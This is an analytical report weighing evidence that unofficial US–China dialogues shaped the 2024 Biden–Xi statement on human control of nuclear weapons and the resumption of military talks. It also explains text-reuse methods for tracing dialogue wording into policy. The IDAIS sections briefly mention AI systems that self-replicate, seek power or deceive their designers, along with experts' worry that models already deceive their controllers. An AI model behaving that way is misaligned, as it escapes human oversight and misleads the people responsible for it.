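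## Two claims of influence on US–China agreements, put to the test

Evangelista could test the claims about Pugwash because Soviet archives opened. No such archives are open yet for the AI dialogues. In September 2026, two Americans told NPR that Track 2 had played a part in agreements between the United States and China, and the public record is good enough to check some of what they said.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in a dialogue on military AI, said this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Sarah Beran, the former National Security Council official, made a more modest claim about the agreement to resume talks between the two militaries. China had cut off those talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of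 the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran said the administration used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, and then negotiated through formal channels. At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

Taken literally, Shanahan's claim is that there would have been no agreement without the dialogues. NPR's reporter wrote more cautiously that they "helped tee up" the agreement. Beran's claim could be true even if no participant ever changed an official's mind.

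### A timeline of the nuclear statement

- In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held their first meeting. The two team leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, published the first results. Both teams had affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the talks should continue. The list does not include nuclear launch decisions.
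- Around 2020 Shanahan, newly retired from the Pentagon, joined another series, probably the one run by INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, its members worked first on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and then on how to test them.
- In April 2021 a third group of American and Chinese experts published a joint paper on cyber threats to nuclear command systems, Perkovich, Levite and colleagues' *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021). One of its authors, Lu Chuanying, also takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.
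- In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the United Nations that they would keep human control over all actions critical to using nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy and did not mention AI.
- In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly proposed requiring "a human in the loop" for nuclear command, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. The State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI but dropped it from the final version, which China in any case declined to sign.
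- In November 2023 the two governments held arms control talks, their first in nearly five years, which then stalled. At Woodside the same month, the presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the summit ended without a concrete AI agreement despite rumors of one.
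- In April 2024 Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* announced that the American and Chinese teams now shared the view that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In May 2024 officials from both countries met in Geneva for their first talks on AI and reached no agreement.
- In September 2024 China declined to endorse a text on military AI, drawn up at a conference in Seoul, that called for human control over nuclear weapons.
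- On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made such a statement before.

### What each version of the claim predicts

Track 2 could have been necessary for the Lima statement, it could have helped, or it could have made no difference. Each possibility should have left different evidence.

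- If Track 2 was necessary, at least one government lacked the idea or rejected it until the dialogues changed that, and officials had no other way to reach agreement.
- If Track 2 helped, participants discussed nuclear decisions before the governments agreed, and told the right officials about it. At least one official then made use of what they reported, perhaps to predict the other side's reaction or to reassure a skeptical superior.
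- If Track 2 made no difference, both governments already held the position and settled the statement through official channels. The experts had merely agreed on something that their governments already believed.

The experts' agreement of April 2024 came seven months before the presidents' statement and closely resembles it, but it is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't show which is correct.

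### Who had the idea first

The United States had made its pledge on human control by 2022, and Sullivan proposed the rule to other nuclear powers the following year, so it did not need Track 2 to give it the idea. Shanahan himself cites the 2022 pledge in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). If the dialogues were necessary, it must be because they changed the Chinese government's position.

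China probably did not need to change its practice. CNAS (2022) reported that nuclear command systems in both China and the United States still required a human decision. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, whatever the other's policy, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If so, China only had to be persuaded to state this policy jointly with the United States.

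It isn't clear when the Chinese experts accepted the principle. The first public sign is from April 2024, but the participants had deliberately kept quiet about their discussions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, recalled at an event for Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the first scenarios included AI and nuclear use, but she gave no date. If the Chinese experts accepted the principle in 2021, before Washington's public proposals, they might have prepared their government for it. If they accepted it only in early 2024, when Sullivan's team was already negotiating, they may simply have known where the talks were heading.

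The idea could also have come to the dialogue from the American government. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was previously Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy, and someone coming from that job would have brought the principle with him.

Agreement among experts was not enough to win over the Chinese government, which declined the Seoul text five months after Brookings announced the shared view. It may have objected to other parts of the text, or to the forum. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how China's position had changed, he said he couldn't speak to its decision-making and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

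### How officials describe the negotiation

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He says it was difficult because the Chinese government is skeptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would have meant taking a different position from Moscow. He calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and does not connect them with the statement. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) also attributes the statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

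Some observers think the agreement was easy to reach. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit", since leaders would hardly want to give a computer control of their most dangerous weapons. Sullivan replies that there is no low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. An easy agreement would have left little for Track 2 to do. If Sullivan is right, the obstacles were political, and scholars could have done nothing about one of them, China's ties with Russia.

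The best case for Track 2 seems to be that the dialogues could have eased suspicion. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report that draws on interviews with Sullivan and people who were in Geneva, Sullivan says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A Chinese scholar who had discussed the subject with Americans for years might have told the foreign ministry that this proposal was sincere. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says that early on each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. He thinks the memos weakened the argument that being careful was pointless because the other side didn't understand the danger. Nothing in the public record shows such reassurance reaching a Chinese official who worked on the Lima statement.

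The Geneva talks are evidence against the idea that Track 2 had prepared the two governments well. Four people who were there told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official and a member of that dialogue, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Track 2 participants knew both sides and should have been well placed to help align those expectations.

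The people who heard most about the dialogues may not have led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author takes part in expert discussions on AI governance, reported that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, rather than the ministry's arms control department. The newsletter took this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a matter of bilateral relations. Sullivan views the meeting more favorably, saying that it produced no significant results but identified areas of risk that needed further work.

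### How Chinese participants tell the story

Chinese members of the dialogue claim much less influence than the Americans do. In June 2026 the Tsinghua center published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In one of the report's essays, Sun Chenghao describes the Geneva talks and the later consensus between Xi and Biden as two steps in official diplomacy. Sun treats Track 2 as a supplementary channel that can build expert consensus to "eventually support official talks", and recommends using it next to work out which other strategic weapons the principle might cover.

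At the Brookings event in January 2025, two months after Lima, Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in the dialogue had agreed on. Just afterward, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the center, said the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding and trust among experts, but that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited.

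The modesty of the Chinese accounts is only weak evidence against Shanahan's claim. A scholar in Beijing has good reason not to claim credit for a decision by Xi, and Xiao was answering a question about the dialogue as a whole. Some publications that carry Chinese views do credit Track 2, though with something else. A China-US Focus article written before Lima says Track 2 channels laid "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments.

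The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are another possible cause of the later agreement. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, says that the talks produced it. That doesn't fit well with the accounts of people who were there. The claim may be true in the sense that the talks identified the topic for further work, but the main evidence is that the agreement came after them, a weakness shared by many claims about Track 2.

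### What the witnesses stand to gain

Shanahan knows the dialogue he attends, but he retired from government in 2020 and does not claim to have seen the negotiation. His claim also gives credit to work he has done unpaid and sometimes had to defend. His 2025 article discusses the Biden–Xi agreement at some length and recommends Track 2 talks for the future, but it does not credit Track 2 with the agreement. The article is about nuclear command, not diplomacy, so the omission is only slight evidence against his later claim.

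Conveners and funders have a stronger interest in claiming influence. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* states that five years of discussion in Brookings' own dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, told the 2025 event that the progress on human control over nuclear weapons came from the two teams publishing their glossary of AI terms. The teams published it in August 2024, after the governments had been negotiating for most of a year, so it can't have started the process. It might have helped the negotiators at the end, although the first six terms, such as "lethality" and "unmanned systems", do not seem to have been the sticking points.

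Sullivan has the opposite interest, since the statement was an achievement of his own team. He could easily have understated what outsiders contributed, or not known about it. But he praises Track 2 in general, so he has no obvious wish to belittle it. MacCarthy and Schonander have less reason to take either side. Brookings published both their argument that only the timing was negotiable and the commentary that credits its own dialogue.

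### How participants brief their governments

If Track 2 helped, what participants learned must have reached officials. On the American side, these contacts are fairly well documented. The dialogue that Shanahan attends met in Thailand in May 2024. Beforehand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it had arranged to see them again afterward. An anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that former officials like him also debrief old colleagues "over a beer".

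The same person made a third claim of influence, saying "with some degree of confidence" that without Track 2, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the Woodside summit. He reasoned that officials need to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to a president. This is plausible, and more modest than Shanahan's claim, because getting a subject onto an agenda is easier than getting an agreement. But AI had other ways onto the agenda. Biden had made it a signature issue by then, and Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) describes his administration's push for global norms on military AI.

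These briefings are weaker evidence about nuclear weapons than they look. The American team went to Thailand to finish standards for testing autonomous weapons and planned to take up chemical and biological weapons next. Shanahan did say that such dialogues should help officials with nuclear command, but DefenseScoop's account of the group's work includes no result on it. The dialogue known to have reached the nuclear principle is the one run by Brookings and Tsinghua. R. David Edelman, an American member who used to work in government, says that officials have no time to hold "100-hour dialogues" themselves and rely on outside experts for ideas.

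Much less is known about how the dialogue reached the Chinese government. Xiao describes a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who meet among themselves and contribute even when they do not attend the dialogue, so what the team learns spreads among scholars. Fu Ying's former post in the foreign ministry gave the Chinese team a senior link to the government. But the anonymous American could only say of his debriefings that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". Beijing was the government that had to change its position, so this is the most important part of the route, and nobody has described it.

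Edelman also points out that Track 2 gives governments "total deniability". Officials who used a dialogue to prepare an agreement would have reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of credit from Sullivan or Chinese officials weakens Shanahan's claim less than it would weaken a similar claim about an official project.

### Grading the evidence

The grades in the table are rough likelihood ratios, put into words.

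| Evidence | Conclusion it supports | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pledge of 2022 and Sullivan's proposal of 2023 | Washington did not need Track 2 for the idea | Strong | No bearing on Beijing |
| Human decisions already required in Chinese nuclear command | The statement changed little in practice | Moderate | Rests on a brief remark by CNAS |
| China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text | Agreement among experts was not enough | Moderate | China may have objected to something else |
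| Badly prepared talks in Geneva | Track 2 had little effect on official talks | Moderate | The agenda was much wider than nuclear weapons |
| Sullivan's account of a year of negotiation | Official diplomacy did most of the work | Moderate | He is describing his own team |
| Experts' agreement, public by April 2024 | Track 2 helped | Weak | Experts may have repeated official views |
| Briefings of Pentagon officials | Track 2 helped | Weak | Known briefings concerned other weapons |
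| Claims by Shanahan, Kahl and Forrest | Track 2 helped or was necessary | Weak | All had a part in the dialogues |
| Chinese participants' modest accounts | Track 2 made little difference | Very weak | Claiming credit could be unwise in Beijing |

The public record does not support the claim that Track 2 was necessary. That would be true only if the dialogues removed an obstacle in Beijing that officials could not have removed themselves, and there is no evidence that they did. The claim that Track 2 helped is plausible, because well-connected people on both sides discussed the subject of the agreement in a dialogue months before the presidents agreed. It is about as likely as not that this made the Chinese government a little more willing to agree, and the record so far does not support a much firmer estimate.

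Even if unofficial dialogues deserve full credit for the statement, the change was limited. The two governments changed what they said, and arguably what they committed to, but neither seems to have changed who decides on a nuclear launch. Sullivan values the statement mostly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI, which he calls "a breaking of the seal".

### Beran's claim is easier to believe

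Beran would know, because she was describing what her own side did. She said "we floated" the ideas and "we took it back into the formal channels". She has an interest in the matter as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which convenes such dialogues. But her admission is slightly awkward for someone in that job, because it confirms what a wary Chinese participant might suspect, that some American proposals in the room come from the White House. That makes it less likely that she invented the account.

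The outcome she describes is also more substantial. According to USIP, the Woodside agreement covered high-level communication between the two militaries. A year later, the White House readout listed contacts between theater commanders, who run military operations in a region, among the channels the presidents wanted to continue. So this agreement was put into practice, at least for a time, while the nuclear statement probably was not.

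In Shanahan's account, ideas move from experts to governments. In Beran's, the ideas were already the government's own, and Track 2 contributed support for official talks, one of the seven routes that Founders Pledge lists. This route doesn't require participants to change their attitudes, so the surveys of trust and empathy that evaluators often rely on would miss it.

Beran does not say how the Chinese side responded, or whether the response changed what the administration then proposed. Even if the formal offer would have had the same terms without the dialogue, the dialogue may have given officials the confidence to make it. But Beran also says the governments had formal channels, so they could have raised the ideas there from the start. The most likely benefit is that the agreement came sooner. Biden and Xi did not meet in person again until Lima, a year after Woodside. If floating the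 ideas early is why the agreement was ready for Woodside, Track 2 may have added up to a year of military contact. The gain was smaller if officials would have been ready anyway or could have agreed between summits.

When officials use unofficial dialogues deliberately, how useful the dialogues are depends on what the officials want. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks and found little interest. The unofficial dialogues continued, but an administration that doesn't want an agreement has no ideas to float in them. This may help explain why, after Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments did not agree to resume official AI talks until the Beijing summit of May 2026. Conveners also can't assume that what worked in 2023 will work under a different president.

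Beran's account also weakens Shanahan's. If the White House was testing ideas on military talks through Track 2 in 2022 and 2023, it may have tested the nuclear principle in the same way. In that case, the principle would have originated with officials, even if Shanahan is right that years of dialogue preceded the agreement.

### What would change the verdict

The most useful documents for testing Shanahan's claim are the agendas and notes of the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings between 2020 and early 2024. They would show who proposed the nuclear principle and when the Chinese participants first accepted it. Brookings could release the dates without naming anyone. If the Chinese side accepted the principle before Washington proposed it publicly, the case for Track 2 would be stronger. If an American introduced it as a White House idea, the dialogue would look like the channel Beran describes.

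Reports from Chinese participants to their government would be even better, but they are unlikely to appear soon. An interview with Fu Ying, or with a retired official from the foreign ministry's arms control department, could fill part of the gap. The interviewer should first ask how the ministry came to accept the sentence, without mentioning Track 2, because an official who brings up the dialogues unprompted gives much better evidence than one who politely agrees that they helped.

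American drafts of the Lima statement and of the negotiators' instructions would show where the wording came from. Biden's presidential records open to public requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, but the relevant files will probably still be classified. Interviews can happen sooner. Candidates include Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who led the American team in Geneva. Beran may be the best person to ask, since she worked on China at the White House when Sullivan's team began to negotiate. Nobody seems to have asked her publicly whether the administration also floated the nuclear principle in Track 2.

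To check her claim, an evaluator would need the dialogue's name, its date and the list of ideas. Participants could then say whether they remember the ideas and whom they told. If the Chinese side asked for something in reply, such as a particular level of officer or the omission of a topic, and the Woodside terms included it, the dialogue did more than carry a message.

Kahl has since proposed that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He makes the suggestion in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by American and Chinese members of the dialogue. The proposal's influence will be easier to trace because it is more specific than human control, and because an evaluator can start asking now whether either government already had it in mind.

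## Tracing wording from dialogue statements into policy texts

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the two presidents endorsed nearly the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but the resemblance did not show whether the dialogue had influenced the presidents. Researchers who study legislation often face this problem because lawmakers seldom say whose draft they copied. These researchers measure text reuse, which is wording that two documents share beyond what chance or common usage would produce. Among the AI dialogues, the method suits the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) best, since participants sign and publish a statement after each meeting.

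### How to score shared wording

A program first splits each document into overlapping sequences of words, often three words long. Take two invented sentences:

- A: "Governments should register all advanced models before public release."
- B: "Developers should register all advanced models before they are sold."

Sentence A has nine words and so seven three-word sequences, starting with "governments should register" and "should register all". Sentence B has eight sequences. The two sentences share four of them, from "should register all" to "advanced models before". The usual overlap score, called the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared sequences by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

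$$J = \frac{4}{7 + 8 - 4} = \frac{4}{11} \approx 0.36$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0. If one text is much longer than the other, the score is low even when the long text contains all of the short one. In that case, researchers divide by the number of sequences in the short text instead, which gives 4/7, or 57%, for sentence A.

Small edits sharply lower this score. If the author of B replaces "advanced" with "powerful", only "should register all" is still a shared sequence, and the score drops to 1/14, or 0.07. Researchers therefore also align the texts, often with the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching stretch, allowing for a few differences. If each matching word adds two points and each differing word subtracts one, the original pair scores 12, for the six words from "should"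 to "before", and the edited pair scores 9.

Neither measure would catch "Firms must put powerful AI on an official list prior to launch", which makes much the same proposal without sharing a word with sentence A. For paraphrases and translations, researchers use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. They compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

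$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

A high cosine similarity shows that two texts agree, but it takes other evidence to show that one came from the other. Two officials who both want governments to register models will write sentences that score high even if they have never read each other's work.

### What the method has found in laws and treaties

Text-reuse analysis has its best record with American state bills. Interest groups write model bills, and legislators who lack the time or staff to draft their own introduce them, sometimes with few changes. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess et al., 2016) used a search engine to find pairs of documents likely to share text, then aligned them. It found 45,405 cases of text shared between state bills and 14,137 between a model bill and a state bill. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic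 and the Center for Public Integrity, counted more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of those became law.

In *Text as Policy*, Linder and colleagues (2020) checked whether shared text between bills is meaningful. Bills that an independent catalog listed under the same policy shared more text than other bills, as did bills whose sponsors had similar politics.

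Treaty negotiators copy even more. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig, 2019) compared several hundred trade agreements and found that most copied more than half of their content word for word from an earlier one. At least 100 copied 80% or more from a single treaty. *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (Allee and Lugg, 2016) compared that agreement with 74 earlier ones that its members had signed. The ten closest matches were all US agreements.

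Dialogue statements most resemble model bills, which private people also write in the hope that officials will adopt them. But lawyers who draft bills have good reasons to reuse a clause that has already held up in court. Diplomats drafting a declaration on AI don't have those reasons, and a Chinese ministry has some reason to avoid wording that readers could trace to a meeting with foreigners. A lack of copied text is therefore weaker evidence that a dialogue had no influence than it would be for a lobbying group.

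### What the scientists proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had held five meetings by June 2026. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, includes the first statement in English and Chinese.

| Meeting | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023; statement published October 31 | Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold; independent audits; immediate shutdown of systems that cross a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
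| Beijing | March 10–11, 2024 | Five red lines; registration of models and training runs above a threshold; market access only for countries whose rules meet global standards |
| Venice | September 5–8, 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good"; incident reporting and contingency plans; proof of safety before deployment; research on verifying other parties' claims |
| Shanghai | July 22–25, 2025 | Safety evaluations before and after release; red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
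| London | April 17–19, 2026 | Joint action against cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors; testing before release; access controls; screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers and regulators. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), adds "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a developer would have to make a detailed safety case.

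The Shanghai signatories worried mainly about evidence that models already deceive the people trying to control them. The London signatories focused more on misuse. They warned that people with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Which ideas came first

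A match between an IDAIS statement and a later policy is weak evidence that the statement influenced it if an official text already contained the idea. In the next table, a dash means that no official text seems to contain the idea.

| Idea | IDAIS statement | Earlier official text | Later official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering or reporting models above a threshold | October 31, 2023 | US executive order, October 30, 2023 | China's first AI safety framework, September 2024 |
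| Power to shut a system down | October 2023 | China's ethical norms for AI, 2021 | China's second framework, September 2025 |
| Self-replication as a danger | March 2024 | Chinese security requirements for generative AI, February 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 |
| Sharing reports of AI incidents | September 2024 | G7 code of conduct for AI developers, October 2023 | US–China incident channel, September 2026 |
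| Non-state actors as a shared threat | April 2026 | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | US–China talks, May 2026 |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | October 2023 | – | – |
| Market access tied to global safety standards | March 2024 | – | – |

Every idea that governments took up after a dialogue had already appeared in some government's text, and governments did not take up the two most distinctive proposals. This pattern would be expected if the scientists mostly repeated ideas already in circulation. It is also consistent with dialogues drawing attention to existing ideas, the route that Founders Pledge rates most highly, and counting words can't distinguish between the two explanations. The table also lists hand-picked ideas, and another reader might choose different ones.

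The first IDAIS statement shows how close together dialogue statements and policy texts can appear. China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, the IDAIS scientists published their statement on October 31, and Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on November 1. According to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023), 28 countries and the EU had agreed to the declaration. The scientists, who met at Ditchley, wanted AI aligned with "their designer's intent", and the Bletchley governments worried about "alignment with human intent". But 28 governments would not have rewritten a declaration overnight, so any influence the dialogue had on it came through conversations earlier that month, perhaps through Sana Khareghani, a signatory who had once headed the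 British government's Office for AI.

The closest match in wording is in the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Two months earlier, the Beijing signatories had said that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Seoul ministers listed "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among their concerns. The passages share four consecutive words and have an overlap score of 2/15, or 0.13. AI evaluators were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, so the ministers probably took it from them. The phrase about approval is a little rarer and might have come from the Beijing statement. Even then, the dialogue would have influenced only other governments, because China did not join the Seoul statement.

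China's plan for global AI governance came out on July 26, 2025, one day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference where it appeared. According to IDAIS, the Shanghai signatories had just presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, but they can hardly have altered a document that was about to go out under the premier's name. A search for their influence on Chinese policy has to start with later texts, such as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a meeting that Xi opened three months after the London dialogue.

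The United States offers less to compare. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration avoided the word "safety". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that a White House adviser stressed adoption and economic growth at an international meeting in the summer of 2026. American officials did pick up the London theme of non-state actors, but they had other reasons. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed them that spring, and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI and cyberattacks in June. *Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns* (Satter, 2026) reports that around the same time the American cyber defense agency cut officials' deadline for dealing with serious vulnerabilities to three days.

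### The strongest match leads to Washington

TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, released its first AI safety framework six months after the Beijing dialogue. Some of its ideas are close to the scientists' red lines. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI might replicate itself, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. It also calls for registering systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". The Beijing signatories had asked for registration above "certain compute or capability thresholds". The two sentences make much the same proposal, but they share no three-word sequence in English.

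Some of the framework's wording is copied, and the clearest examples come from two earlier government texts. Its drafters call for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", a phrase that also appears in the English version of China's own initiative of October 2023. According to its opening paragraph, the framework exists to implement that initiative.

The other source is Biden's executive order, which defined a dangerous model partly by whether it could make it easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The Chinese drafters warn about AI that makes it easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" such weapons. Both texts then cover automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities against "a wide range of potential targets", and both introduce the two dangers as serious risks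 to security, the economy and public health. The order of the verbs and topics is too specific for coincidence. A translator who knew the American text could explain a phrase or two but not the whole structure.

American wording reached a Chinese government document in a field where scientists from both countries were meeting privately. But the drafters did not need a dialogue to find it, because the executive order was on the White House website. A dialogue participant may have recommended the order to them, but the text contains no evidence of this. Every other match on the list needs the same caution, since a government can also get a foreign idea by reading published documents.

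### Comparisons of American and Chinese texts

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how much of the IDAIS statements later appeared in official policy. The existing comparisons cover how far the two countries agree.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues analyzed 44 documents collected in April 2024, including laws, standards, company papers and reports on new models. About twice as many were Chinese as American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and tagged each relevant passage with the risk and the policy approach it discussed. Two authors independently graded the overlap between the Chinese and American documents in each category as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.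 Transparency toward users was among the areas of strong overlap.

The study gives a good picture of where the two countries' concerns overlapped in early 2024. It can't test the influence of dialogues, because the researchers left out international declarations and think-tank reports and finished collecting documents only weeks after the Beijing statement. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, so a reader can't tell how much the grades depend on who assigned them. Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked, supplied a large share of the American passages. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, so an evaluator of IDAIS would want a second team to repeat the study.

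Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by senior scientists and officials. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and chose passages that acknowledged extreme dangers. They found experts in both countries who worry about systems that escape human control. The collection doesn't show how common this worry is, because they selected for it and, as they state, did not intend the search to be systematic. It is more useful for dating ideas. For example, it includes a TC260 rule that providers of generative AI should be careful with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". TC260 issued the final version on February 29, 2024, ten days before the Beijing dialogue opened.

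### Why similar wording can mislead

Two texts can share wording because both drew on a third, even if their writers had no contact. The Ditchley statement's demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety had appeared a week earlier in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others. The figure is specific enough to look like a good tracer, but if a government adopted it, an evaluator would still have to work out which text its officials had read.

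Some people also contribute to both dialogue statements and official documents. Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists contributors who signed the Shanghai statement, including Tian Tian, Xu Wei and Pan Xudong. Phrases shared by these texts may show only that the same people reuse their own wording. But if a scientist learns something at the Shanghai dialogue and puts it into an official document in Singapore, the dialogue has influenced that document. To tell which happened, the evaluator has to find out where that person first used the phrase.

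Dialogues also take ideas from governments, and their statements sometimes show this. The Venice signatories praised the AI safety institutes that governments had set up after the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and said their own proposal built on companies' existing voluntary commitments. A later policy on safety institutes or company commitments would match the Venice text because that text already followed earlier policy.

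Fashionable terms can also produce false matches. The Ditchley and Venice scientists called AI safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits when one makes AI safer. In its 2025 action plan, the Chinese government described AI itself as a possible "international public good", which is an argument for sharing the technology with poorer countries. Chinese diplomats had used that phrase for the Belt and Road infrastructure program for years. Software that scores phrases would count a match, although the two claims support quite different policies.

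Translation makes wording harder to trace. In the Chinese text of the Ditchley statement, "global public good" became 全球的共同利益, "the common interest of the world", while the Venice statement used the standard economic term, 全球公共产品. A search for the Venice term would therefore miss the Ditchley statement. Even the same English sentence can be translated very differently. CHAI and IDAIS each give a Chinese version of the Ditchley statement's opening sentence, and the risks are "intolerable" in one and "unacceptable" in the other. Ignoring punctuation, the two versions share 22 of 78 distinct three-character sequences, an overlap score of 0.28. A Chinese policy that copied one version exactly would still score poorly against the other, so evaluators should compare policies with every published translation.

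The most important influence may not appear in any text. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from FAR.AI, reports that senior Chinese officials met the Beijing signatories on the second day and "expressed enthusiasm" for their statement. This is the organizers' account, and officials are usually polite to prominent guests. Still, an official who left that meeting more worried about self-replicating systems might have asked for a secret study or blocked a project, and comparing public documents would not reveal either.

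### Placebos, drafts and rare phrases

A placebo statement is a text that covers the same subject as the dialogue's statement but cannot have affected the policy. The evaluator scores both texts in the same way to estimate how much resemblance to expect without any influence.

The Venice statement can serve as a placebo test for China's first framework, because TC260 released the framework within days of the meeting, too soon for the statement to have influenced it. The Venice signatories asked for model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and monitoring after release, and the framework includes all four. By a rough count, the framework shares nearly as many proposals with the Venice statement as with the Beijing statement, which came six months earlier. Most of the overlap with the Beijing statement may therefore be what any two AI safety documents from 2024 would share.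 The test is imperfect because some Venice participants could have known about the framework in advance. A second test, using a statement from a group with no contacts in China, would help.

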